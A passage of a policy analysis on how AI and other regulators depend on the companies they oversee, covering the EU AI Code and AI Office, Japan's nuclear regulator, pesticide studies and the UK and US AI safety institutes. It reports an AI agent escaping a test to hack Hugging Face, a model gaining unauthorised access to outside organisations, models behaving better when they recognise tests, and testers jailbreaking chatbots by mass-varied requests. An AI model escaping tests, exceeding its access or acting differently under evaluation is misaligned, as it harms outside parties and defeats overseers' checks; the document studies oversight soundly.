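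Companies that develop the models also attended special workshops with the experts in charge, without the other participants. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl complained that large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early in the process, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions*. Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* names Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies with this access. The workshops may have been justified, since the experts needed to know what developers could test and how. But with no critics present, nobody could immediately challenge a company that exaggerated how hard a test was.

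The drafts of the Code were public, so outsiders could see what changed. Early drafts included large-scale discrimination among the risks that developers of the most advanced models had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks they could consider. In the final version, published that July, the four risks that every such developer must assess are:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
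- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control over the model.

Developers must also look for other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but have more discretion over which ones they identify. Civil society groups objected to the change. Companies had lobbied for a narrower code, so their influence is a plausible explanation. The drafters may also have decided that discrimination fitted better under the rules for high-risk systems.

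OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code went beyond the AI Act. Signatures are an ambiguous measure of a code's strength, because companies would happily sign one that required nothing new and might refuse one over a single copyright clause.

The Code helps to answer a common defence of industry drafting, that outsiders write standards nobody can use. Independent experts controlled the Code's final wording, and most of the leading Western developers still accepted it. The Commission makes a version of this defence when it says that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and McCarty's argument about complexity leads to the same conclusion. Producing the Code evidently required consulting companies, but not having them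 draft it. However, the experts in charge included some of the world's best-known AI researchers, so the Code's success does not suggest that officials without technical training could have written it.

Independent drafters may also borrow more from companies than their independence implies. The safety chapter requires developers to write a framework for assessing and managing risks, and several had already published one voluntarily. Shrishak said companies with a policy ready had the same advantage in JTC 21. Work there often began with an empty page and an open call for contributions, so such a company could "set the frame".

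The Code does not carry the presumption of conformity, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models. If it does request them, a standards committee will have to address many of the same issues as Bengio and his colleagues. Researchers could then compare the two texts clause by clause, but without the committee's minutes they would struggle to find out who asked for each change.

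## Whether an overseer can build its own means of judging

Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, could weigh what AI companies told him against decades of his own research. Most officials have never done the work they oversee and have to learn about it from the people who do. An overseer that wants to rely less on companies therefore has to decide what kind of knowledge its staff need.

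### Two kinds of expertise

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of specialist knowledge in their 2007 book *Rethinking Expertise*. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, while those with interactional expertise cannot but have spent enough time among specialists to follow their arguments and ask sensible questions.

Interactional expertise can let an outsider discuss a field well enough to pass for a specialist. Collins spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves. When he and a physicist answered the same written questions, most of the judges, who worked in the field, could not tell which was the physicist. His answers did not show that he could build a detector or find the fault in a broken one.

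In the Boeing 787 battery case, a regulator's engineer with interactional expertise could have followed the battery maker's account of its nail test, but an engineer who had tested large batteries would have been more likely to spot the test's weaknesses.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies the distinction to AI. He thinks regulators now rely on interactional expertise, and that it "starts to run out" as models become more capable than the people overseeing them. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Tests can also show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. A nuclear inspector has an easier job, because an inspector can count centrifuges without matching the abilities of the people who built them.

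Contributory expertise would not remove these difficulties, because even the researchers who build a model may be unable to tell whether it behaves differently when tested. But it would help an overseer notice a badly designed test or an implausible result, which the FAA failed to do with the battery.

An overseer also needs less knowledge for some tasks than for others. Rost points out that a regulator can order a company to shut a system down without understanding how it works. He rated six arrangements for governing AI, and US regulation of medical devices that use AI showed the least strain, partly because the regulator can recall a device. But he made the ratings alone and offers his findings as hypotheses. With only six cases, he could not separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions.

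### Japan's new nuclear regulator

Japan rebuilt its nuclear regulator after the Fukushima disaster of March 2011. In July 2012 the parliamentary commission that investigated the disaster called it man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, the company that ran the plant. The commission concluded that the regulators lacked the expertise and the commitment to keep nuclear power safe. The main regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear energy, and its officials rotated between jobs, which gave them little time to become specialists.

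The Nuclear Regulation Authority took over in September 2012. Most of its first employees came from the bodies it replaced, so it started with little new knowledge. In 2014 it absorbed a separate government organisation of technical specialists, which brought its staff to about 1,000. The law that created it barred staff, in principle, from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power.

A review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited in January 2016. It found the new authority independent and transparent but said it needed stronger technical skills and better inspections. In April 2020 the authority introduced an inspection system that gave its inspectors much freer access to plants and records.

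A dispute over the Tsuruga nuclear plant suggests that the authority's reviewers had become harder to mislead. In 2020 they noticed that the plant's owner, Japan Atomic Power, had rewritten descriptions of rock samples from the site. The samples mattered because Japan does not allow a reactor above an active fault. The authority interrupted its review to investigate, and in November 2024 it refused to let the plant's second reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault under it. This was the authority's first refusal under the safety rules introduced after Fukushima.

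The reviewers had to read the company's geological records closely enough to see that the records had changed and that the change mattered, but they did not have to drill their own samples. The authority also had stricter rules and more independence than its predecessor, so the refusal cannot show how much of the improvement came from expertise.

### Glyphosate and the register of studies

An overseer can employ specialists and still rely heavily on a company's account. In the European Union, a company that wants to sell a pesticide pays for the safety studies and submits them with a review of published research. A member state then drafts an assessment, which the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) uses to reach its own conclusion. Germany drafted the assessment of glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup, for the renewal that the EU granted in 2017.

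Members of the European Parliament commissioned an analysis of the German text from Stefan Weber, a specialist in detecting plagiarism, and Helmut Burtscher-Schaden, a biochemist at an environmental group that campaigned against glyphosate. They reported in January 2019 that assessors had copied about half of the chapters on published health studies from the companies' application without saying so. The copied text included the companies' judgments of other scientists' research.

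Germany's risk assessment institute rejected the charge of plagiarism. It said assessors commonly reuse an applicant's text once they have checked it and agree with it. The copied text cannot settle the dispute, because it would look the same whether or not the assessors had checked it. A record of which studies the assessors had read in full, and which of the companies' conclusions they had changed, would have been better evidence.

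Companies can also leave studies out of their applications. In 2023 the researchers Axel Mie and Christina Rudén examined 35 studies that companies had submitted to American regulators on how pesticides affect the developing brain. The companies had not given nine of them to the European authorities during the pesticides' assessments. Reading the applications in full would not necessarily have told a European assessor that those nine existed.

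A 2019 EU law addresses this problem. Since March 2021, companies and laboratories have had to notify EFSA of any study meant to support an application before they start it. EFSA can then compare the registered studies with those the company submits. If a registered study is missing, or the application contains one that nobody registered, the authorities can refuse to consider the application unless the company has a good reason. In exceptional cases, the Commission can also ask EFSA to commission its own study.

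In Milgrom and Roberts's model, an overseer needs to know which tests exist to interpret silence, and the register provides that knowledge. Its results are hard to judge so far because safety studies can take years and companies may still use those they began before March 2021. The rule is also harder to enforce on laboratories outside Europe. Repeating Mie and Rudén's comparison for studies begun after the March 2021 deadline would show whether companies now withhold fewer.

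### The arithmetic of checking

Few overseers can afford to check everything. Suppose companies send in 300 submissions, of which nine are false, and the overseer picks 50 at random and checks them thoroughly. It will miss all nine only if they all fall among the 250 that it does not check. The chance of that is:

(250/300) × (249/299) × … × (242/292) ≈ 0.19

The overseer therefore has about an 81% chance of finding at least one false submission. This assumes that it chooses submissions to check at random and that a check always exposes a false one. If a check exposed a false submission only 60% of the time, the overseer's chance of finding at least one would fall to just over 60%. If the overseer merely repeated a test that a company had designed its product to cheat, as American regulators did with Volkswagen's diesels, its chance could be close to zero.

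A company deciding whether to lie cares about a different number, the chance that the overseer will check its own submission. Here that is 50 in 300, or one in six. Suppose a successful lie gains the company €50 million, and a lie that the overseer catches gains nothing and costs €100 million. If *p* is the chance of detection, the company's average profit from lying, in millions of euros, is:

50 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 50 − 150*p*

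Lying is profitable unless *p* is more than one in three. If the company could keep the €50 million even after getting caught, the overseer would have to catch more than half of all lies. Both figures apply to a company that cares only about money and knows its chance of detection. A lower chance of detection would deter a company that also fears for its reputation.

| Submissions checked, of 300 | Chance of finding at least one of nine false ones | Chance of catching any particular one | Average profit from a lie |
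|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 81% | 17% | €25m |
| 100 | 98% | 33% | €0 |
| 150 | 99.8% | 50% | −€25m |

An overseer that checks 50 submissions will probably discover that some companies are lying, but to make lying unprofitable it would have to check more than 100 or raise the cost of a detected lie above €250 million. It could also use what it finds to choose which companies to check next.

Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so an AI regulator would not have 300 companies to sample. It could instead rerun a random selection of the many tests each company reports. Neither approach would find a test the company had left out, so a register is a useful addition to random checks.

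### What the EU AI Office can demand

Until August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office could not force the developers of the most advanced AI models to let it test those models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by that May, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had also held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model, but could not say whether they would lead to access.

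Since 2 August the Office has had enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it can:

- require a developer to produce documents and other information showing that it complies with the AI Act;
- evaluate a model itself if that information is not enough;
- require the developer to correct a problem and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

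The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company can incur it for ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or obstructing an evaluation, as well as for breaking the underlying rules. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million.

Even that may not deter a company that expects to get away with hiding a test result. Suppose that hiding it would let the same company release a model early and earn an extra €1 billion, which it would lose if caught, in addition to paying the fine. Hiding the result would be profitable unless the chance of detection was above 62.5% (1,000 divided by 1,600). Losing access to the European market could cost the company far more than the fine. Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects orders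 to correct problems to outnumber large fines in the first year.

The Office first used its powers in late August. It sent one set of requests to developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor their models once they are on the market. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks.

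Lawyers describe the requests differently. Mondaq calls them legally binding and dates them to 29 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August and says they were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems the Office supervises, a company may decline to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading answer. Mätzler's firm represents model developers in the EU, so he may have seen the requests himself.

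In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the Office had asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Euronews linked the requests to two incidents that summer. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, the Office had already found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

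This is modest evidence that the new powers matter. Before August the Office could only have asked for more information, whereas now a company that misleads it risks a large fine. But the Office is still asking companies to describe themselves, and it has not announced an evaluation of its own.

### Who will read the answers

The AI Office team responsible for the most advanced models has 37 officials, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report based on Politico's coverage. Other estimates range from about 35 to 40. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report, puts the whole office at about 145 staff and says supervising these models will probably take more than 150 people. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

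These figures don't separate officials who can test a model from lawyers and policy staff. A team of 37 with 25 experienced researchers could check far more than a team of the same size with five.

The team also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Matthieu Delescluse, appointed in January 2026, has a doctorate in neuroscience and a long career in telecommunications policy and EU technology funding, but no direct experience in AI safety. That need not be a serious weakness if he has specialists to rely on. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and can consult a panel of 60 outside experts. The panel gives it access to contributory expertise without having to hire each expert, although outside advisers may also have ties to the companies.

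### Systems the overseer does not know exist

A power to demand records is useful only if the overseer knows what to ask for. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines AI systems that a company uses itself and does not release. Such a system might write the company's software or run experiments for its next model. It may have fewer safeguards than the public version and more access to the company's computers.

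Customers, researchers, journalists and competitors can notice problems with a model once a company releases it, but not with a system the company keeps internal. A regulator may have the right to inspect an internal system's code but no reason to ask, because it does not know the system exists. It may not even be able to tell whether the law applies, since that can depend on how much computing power the company used and what the system does.

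Kwon and Casper compared three laws and one bill as they stood in January 2026.

| Measure | What the regulator can learn about internal systems | What it may not learn |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The company's general safety framework, and serious incidents | Detailed test results for a model that never reaches the market |
| California's SB 53 | Quarterly risk summaries, and incidents within 15 days | The test data behind the summaries, and which companies the law covers |
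| New York's RAISE Act | Quarterly risk summaries, incidents within 72 hours, and the names of covered companies | The test data, and which internal systems each company has |
| A proposed federal law, the AI Risk Evaluation Act | Code, training data and the model itself, on request | Which companies to ask |

A company's reports can also become outdated. The company might assess an internal system in January, then retrain it daily and connect it to new tools throughout February. By March the system could be much more capable, but the company might not report this if it considered each change minor. The state laws require quarterly summaries, but companies mostly decide which changes to report sooner.

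Lawyers also disagree about how far the AI Act reaches inside a company. Kwon and Casper think it probably covers most models that a company puts to practical use internally. But the Act generally exempts tests before release, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), and this left it unclear whether the Act covered the Hugging Face attack. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). Both readings could be partly right, because everyday use of a model differs from testing. Companies could then have an incentive to describe everyday use as testing.

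The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic came to the Office's attention because the models reached other organisations. If the models had damaged only their own company's systems, nobody outside the company would have had a reason to notice. A duty to report incidents helps only after something has gone wrong.

Regulators could close part of the gap by requiring companies to register internal systems before using them. Kwon and Casper suggest two ways to decide which systems the rules should cover. The first is by what a system does, such as whether it works on sensitive infrastructure, which targets the risk well but relies on the company's own description. The second is by a threshold for the total computing power a system uses, which is easier to verify but could include harmless systems and miss dangerous ones.

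A company could still leave a system off the register, but the omission would be a clear violation that an employee could recognise and report without having to judge whether the system was dangerous. The AI Office already has a tool that lets employees and contractors report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Kwon and Casper warn that whistleblowers take career risks even with legal protection, so an overseer should not rely on them alone.

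### Pay, retention and computing

Dagens PS attributes much of the AI Office's slow hiring to EU pay scales, which cannot compete with AI salaries in the private sector. The total cost of a larger team may be less of an obstacle than getting permission to pay a few engineers more than their managers. If the Office hired 123 more people, to reach the 160 that the think tanks want, at €200,000 each, it would spend an extra €24.6 million a year. That is a small fraction of the largest fine it could impose on a single big company. The British and American AI safety institutes have to compete for the same people.

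Keeping specialists may be harder than hiring them. Contributory expertise fades when people stop doing the work, and in AI it probably fades quickly. A researcher who spends three years reading companies' reports may end up able to do little more than discuss them. An overseer can slow this by letting its specialists run experiments and publish research, but that takes time away from supervision. A rule like Japan's, which bars nuclear regulatory staff from returning to the ministries that promote nuclear power, protects independence but can also discourage good candidates by limiting their later careers.

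Testing also takes computing power. If a laboratory runs the overseer's tests on its own computers, the overseer saves money, but the laboratory may be able to see the tests and prepare for them. If the overseer runs the model itself, it needs expensive hardware and enough security to stop anyone from stealing the model. Kwon and Casper note that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines have found ways to handle confidential material, but these methods require secure facilities and trained staff.

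A small overseer could rerun a few of a company's tests, chosen at random, and design some of its own that the company had not seen, without having to reproduce all of the company's work. Even this would require people who know how to build a good test.

### How to tell whether capacity changes decisions

An overseer could test whether its own expertise makes a difference, which counting staff or published tests would not show. Officials would first record a provisional decision based only on the company's evidence. A separate team would then run its own checks without seeing that decision, and the officials would record whether the team's results changed their minds. If the overseer chose the cases at random, it could estimate how often its own work mattered.

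A changed decision is not always better, so the overseer would also have to follow what happened afterwards, for example whether a model it had restricted turned out to be dangerous when others tested it. Serious accidents are rare, so the overseer might have to rely on smaller failures and on later tests by independent researchers.

Specialists may be worth their cost even if they rarely change the overseer's decisions, because their presence may lead companies to report more accurately, as in Agrell and Gautier's model. To test this, the overseer could announce that it would rerun tests in one randomly chosen area and not in another, then secretly check both. If companies reported more accurately in the area they expected it to check, its ability to check would be improving their evidence even before its specialists corrected anything.

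## How far AI safety institutes depend on the laboratories they test

Britain and the United States each set up a government body in November 2023 to test advanced AI models with its own specialists. Neither body can stop a company from releasing a model. Both were originally called the AI Safety Institute. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and, by November 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

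The British institute grew out of a meeting with the heads of companies it now tests. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street in 2023. He recalled them saying that the pace of progress had surprised even them. This was probably partly an honest warning and partly an early chance to shape how the government thought about AI.

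The two bodies have similar powers but very different resources.

| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 100 | Fewer than a third as many |
| Public money | Roughly $80m to $90m a year | $10m a year, plus a loan |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Publication | Publishes some findings and keeps many private | Halted in June 2026 on White House orders |
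| Leadership in 2026 | Interim director | Two directors left, then an acting director |

### Who works there

Several of their most senior technical people came from the laboratories.

| Person | Post | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist, UK | Led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, UK | Worked on governance at OpenAI |
| Ian Hogarth | Chair, UK | Technology investor and early backer of Anthropic |
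| Adam Beaumont | Interim director, UK | Senior AI officer at GCHQ, an intelligence agency |
| Paul Christiano | Senior adviser, US | Led alignment research at OpenAI |
| Collin Burns | Director, US, for four days in April 2026 | Researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Chris Fall | Director, US, April to July 2026 | Led the Department of Energy's science office |
| Arvind Raman | Acting head, US, since July 2026 | Dean of engineering at Purdue University |

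The table may overstate how close the institutes' staff as a whole are to the laboratories. The British institute also recruits from universities and the intelligence agencies. Xander Davies, who leads one of its testing teams, attended Harvard and then chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. But Irving and Leung hold the two top technical posts, so they have more say than most of the staff over what the institute tests and how.

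*Why I joined AISI* gives Irving's reasons for leaving a laboratory to join the British institute in April 2024. He thinks most people at the laboratories mean well but face constant market pressure to put speed ahead of caution. He also worried that safety research inside a laboratory speeds up AI as well as making it safer. He joined the institute partly because few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy.

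Someone who leaves a company for those reasons seems unlikely to want to do it favours. But the essay is also a recruitment piece, and ends by inviting researchers to apply. A person can also reject a laboratory's pace and still share its ideas about which dangers matter and what counts as a good test. The SEC accountants who were easier on their old firms' clients had left those firms too, and may not have known they were being lenient.

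### Pay and the tour of duty

Staff below the senior leaders at the British institute can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. Many turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies, so they presumably care about the work. A researcher who could have earned $2 million a year at a laboratory, a hypothetical but plausible figure, would give up about $3.6 million in pay over two years at the institute.

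Some of them call it a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the US centre needed enough money to attract talented people for tours of duty, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported. Unlike a secondee, a researcher on a two-year tour has no guaranteed job to return to, but the laboratories are the obvious next employers. The whole tour would also fall within the period when the SEC's reviewers were most lenient towards their old firms' clients.

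As with other regulators, the hope of a later job may also make a tester tougher, since finding a serious flaw demonstrates the tester's skill to a laboratory that hires people to attack its own models. But that hope gives the tester less reason to insist on publishing the flaw.

Hogarth had a more direct interest because he owned part of Anthropic, though he sold his stake after joining the institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and as of May 2026 investors might soon value it at $900 billion, 225 times as much. His stake would not necessarily have grown by that much, because an early investor's share shrinks when a company issues new stock, but he told The New York Times that selling had been expensive.

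It was better for the chair to sell his stake in Anthropic than to recuse himself. The institute tests only a handful of leading companies, and a chair who left the room whenever it discussed one of them or a rival would have missed much of its work. The sale removed his financial interest in Anthropic's success, but not whatever belief in the company had led him to invest.

Under general US ethics rules, federal employees should not work on specific matters involving a company they worked for in the past year if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, unless their agency allows them to. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, so the one-year period had ended by the time he joined the US centre. Judged by the SEC results, one year is too short.

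### The director who lasted four days

Another way to deal with a person's laboratory connection is to exclude them, as Burns's brief appointment shows. Accounts differ. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the Commerce Department, which houses the centre, chose Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. A Wall Street Journal report, carried by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, said the White House abruptly asked Burns to resign days after he started.

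Some officials believed Burns's departure was due to the administration's feud with Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the defence secretary had declared it a "supply chain risk". Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* states as fact that the administration pushed Burns out over his ties to the company.

If the press accounts are right, officials objected to one particular laboratory, for reasons that had little to do with whether Burns could test its models fairly. They do not seem to have been applying a general rule against directors who have just left a laboratory the centre tests, though an administration could reasonably adopt one. The centre kept Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, although he had left the company five years earlier and was not the director.

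Fall, his successor, had no such background. He resigned after three months, and the administration did not explain why. Raman, who runs the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), then became acting head. The US centre's leadership now has fewer visible ties to AI companies, but the centre has had three heads since April.

### An adviser on OpenAI's board

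In September 2026 Christiano took a post at OpenAI without leaving the government. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, confirmed that he had joined its board and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI. He is also a non-voting observer on the company's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) had described him as a director of both boards.

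The foundation said that Christiano would remain a senior technical adviser at the US centre and would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. The recusal from evaluations is broader than usual and covers the risk that he might help OpenAI by being hard on its rivals.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the centre as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington and gives Christiano as its example, but the wider recusal keeps him out of the centre's main job. It is also hard to say what counts as an OpenAI matter. A general standard for testing AI agents would apply to OpenAI along with everyone else, and an adviser could help write it without looking at a model.

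Recusal also cannot make him forget what he already knows about how the government tests models. That knowledge could help OpenAI make its systems safer or prepare for the tests. His colleagues at the centre may find it awkward to criticise a company when they know he oversees its safety.

Christiano explained his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He thinks there is a meaningful risk that people will permanently lose control of advanced AI. He puts it at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stresses that these estimates are subjective. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce it significantly, and said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices.

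That argument has some force, because the US centre cannot block a model, while the OpenAI committee Christiano joined can apparently halt a release. The evidence for this is a memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general, which one reader quoted when *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. On paper, Christiano may have more influence over OpenAI's next release than he had in government. Other readers doubted that the committee would use its authority against the company's management.

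The sharpest critic in that discussion argued that AI companies had captured the field of AI safety, and that working with OpenAI had led safety researchers, the critic included, to behave with less integrity. This claim covers the whole profession, so it would apply to the government's testers even if none of them owned shares. The critic's evidence was firsthand experience, which carries some weight but does not show how common the problem is.

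Another reader thought it reasonable for some experts to join powerful institutions and give up their public voice while others stayed independent. Christiano had written much less in public since joining the government. In a field with so few specialists, every expert an institute hires leaves one fewer outside critic who might challenge its findings or a laboratory's.

When a reader asked about his finances, Christiano replied that he held no OpenAI shares when he joined NIST and still held none. He had signed the company's standard leaving agreement. The reader described it as including a lifelong promise not to interfere with OpenAI's relations with its employees, suppliers and investors, but Christiano disagreed with the legal and practical analysis behind that description. If such a promise did restrict a government tester, selling shares would not remove the restriction.

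### What the laboratories let them see

The US centre signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says the new agreements provide for pre-release evaluations and other research.

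A company gives testers access to a model, often before the public can use it. The testers try to make it do things it should refuse to do, or measure how well it performs a dangerous task. They tell the company what they found, and the company tries to fix any problems and reports back. In one test at the British institute, specialists asked a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. When it refused, they used their own software to send it thousands of varied requests until it complied.

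When an AI safety institute runs its own tests, it designs them, chooses the conditions and sees the raw results, so a company can't leave out the attempts that went badly. This removes one kind of dependence that misled the Federal Aviation Administration over the Boeing 787's batteries.

The British institute's researchers do not learn how the leading companies train and build their models, according to The New York Times. That can make the results of even a well-designed test hard to interpret. If a laboratory trained its model on questions like the institute's, the model might refuse those questions but answer similar ones that nobody had thought to ask. A model may also have learned to recognise a test and behave better during it, as Volkswagen's software did in emissions tests. The institute studies whether models do this, but it has to infer the answer from their behaviour, without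 the laboratory's training records, which might contain useful clues.

The companies also decide who gets access to their models. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it feared that the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. The British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States given the model for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement. By May, the EU's AI Office had met Anthropic several times but still had no access. Anthropic may have chosen the British because they were the most capable testers, because it trusted them to keep the model secure, or because it preferred an examiner with no legal power over it. All three would be sensible reasons for a company, and an institute that wants to be chosen again has reason to consider each of them.

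No law makes a laboratory hand over its next model, so an institute that criticises a laboratory risks losing access to its future models. This risk can give the institute a reason to soften its findings even if the laboratory makes no threat. Suppose the institute values each model it tests at 10, and values publishing a harsh finding in full, instead of a milder version, at an extra 4. If it expects to test five more of the laboratory's models, its future access is worth 50. It would do better to soften the finding if publishing it in full carried more than an 8% chance of losing that access (4 divided by 50). If it expected to test ten more models, the threshold would be 4%.

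A laboratory that shut out the institute would itself lose expert testing that costs it little, and journalists and ministers would ask why it had ended access. If the institute is confident that no company would do this, it can publish what it likes. The risk that it will hold back findings therefore depends on how likely it thinks a laboratory is to shut it out, and outsiders have little evidence of what it thinks.

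The US centre can test some models without relying on their developers for access. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that the centre has published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Their developers had released them openly, so anyone could download and test them, and a critical report did not put future access at risk.

### Who sees the results first

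The British institute tells companies about the flaws it finds. It publishes some of its research but shares much of it only with certain government agencies and companies. One good reason for this is that a published method for getting past a model's safeguards would help criminals until the company fixed the problem.

The same arrangement could hide a weak finding or a softened one. A company that sees a result early can correct a factual mistake or argue that the wording is too strong. A reader who sees only the final version cannot tell which happened, or whether a finding was removed. The institute could reduce the doubt without revealing anything dangerous by publishing a list of the models it tested, the dates, and the number of serious flaws that it reported and the company fixed.

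Some of the British institute's findings reach the public through the companies, which publish a document describing the abilities and risks of each major model. Transformer found that OpenAI's document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable all mention several vulnerabilities that the institute discovered, but none that the US centre discovered.

Transformer takes this as a sign that the British institute is better at the work, which may well be true, since it has far more staff. But the companies wrote the documents and chose what to include. The American testers may have found flaws that the companies did not mention or that the government wanted to keep secret. The documents are therefore better evidence that the British institute finds real problems than that the American one does not.

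### Money

Press reports differ on the size of the budget gap between the US centre and the British institute. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, published in November 2026, puts the British institute's budget at about eight times the US centre's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times.

The difference probably comes from a loan. The Associated Press counts only the $10 million that Congress provides each year. Transformer adds half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, for a total of about $15 million. The two reports imply similar British budgets, since eight times $10 million is $80 million and almost six times $15 million is a little under $90 million. The New York Times gives a larger figure of £360 million, or about $480 million, without saying what period it covers. That amount would last between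 five and six years at $80 million to $90 million a year.

Public funding protects both bodies from one form of pressure. Some laboratories pay private evaluators for tests, but none pays these two bodies, so a company cannot punish them for a bad result by taking its business elsewhere.

An institute's budget can still be too small to make it independent of the laboratories. If the US centre employed 30 people at a hypothetical $250,000 each, including overheads, they would take up three-quarters of its $10 million. The remaining $2.5 million would have to cover everything else, including computing and security, so the centre would be tempted to use a laboratory's computers or accept its results for tests the centre could not afford to repeat. Congress has provided the same $10 million for three years, while the models have become much harder to test.

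A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously in June would write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, and Transformer reports that a House rule capped the figure at $20 million. The law would make the centre harder for a president to abolish, but the centre would do much the same work as now and so would still rely on companies to cooperate.

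OpenAI has also asked the government to give the centre more money and responsibility. A company that wanted weak oversight would be unlikely to do that if it expected the centre to cause it serious trouble, but it might prefer testers it knows to national security officials who could delay its products. In June the White House was moving control towards those officials, and analysts told the Wall Street Journal that companies might worry about delays. OpenAI may also think that competent testing is good for everyone. Whatever OpenAI's motives, a testing body that relies on a company it tests to argue for its budget has another reason to stay on good terms with that company.

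The centre also faces a conflict because it sits within the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to promote economic growth. Some lawmakers think this could clash with a safety mission and have discussed moving the centre to another department. Japan's old nuclear regulator and the American offshore drilling regulator had similar conflicts. Britain's institute has a similar problem because it belongs to the department responsible for expanding the use of AI.

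### What the unfavourable findings prove

The British institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. In spring 2026 its testers got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. The institute also found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a company's network much faster than a skilled person, who would need about 20 hours.

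This record is strong evidence that the laboratories have not thoroughly captured the institute. It is weaker evidence against smaller degrees of leniency, because many of the findings do the companies little harm. Davies says that companies strengthen their systems with the institute's help. Repairing a flaw before release saves a company trouble, and a report that a model is alarmingly good at hacking can even add to the model's reputation. Anthropic itself had announced that Mythos was too dangerous to release.

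A finding that harmed a laboratory's interests would be a better sign of independence, such as a conclusion that its public claims about a model's safety were false or that it should not release a model it had already advertised. The institute cannot block a release, so it seldom has to make such a decision, and a laboratory has less to gain from influencing it than from influencing the FAA.

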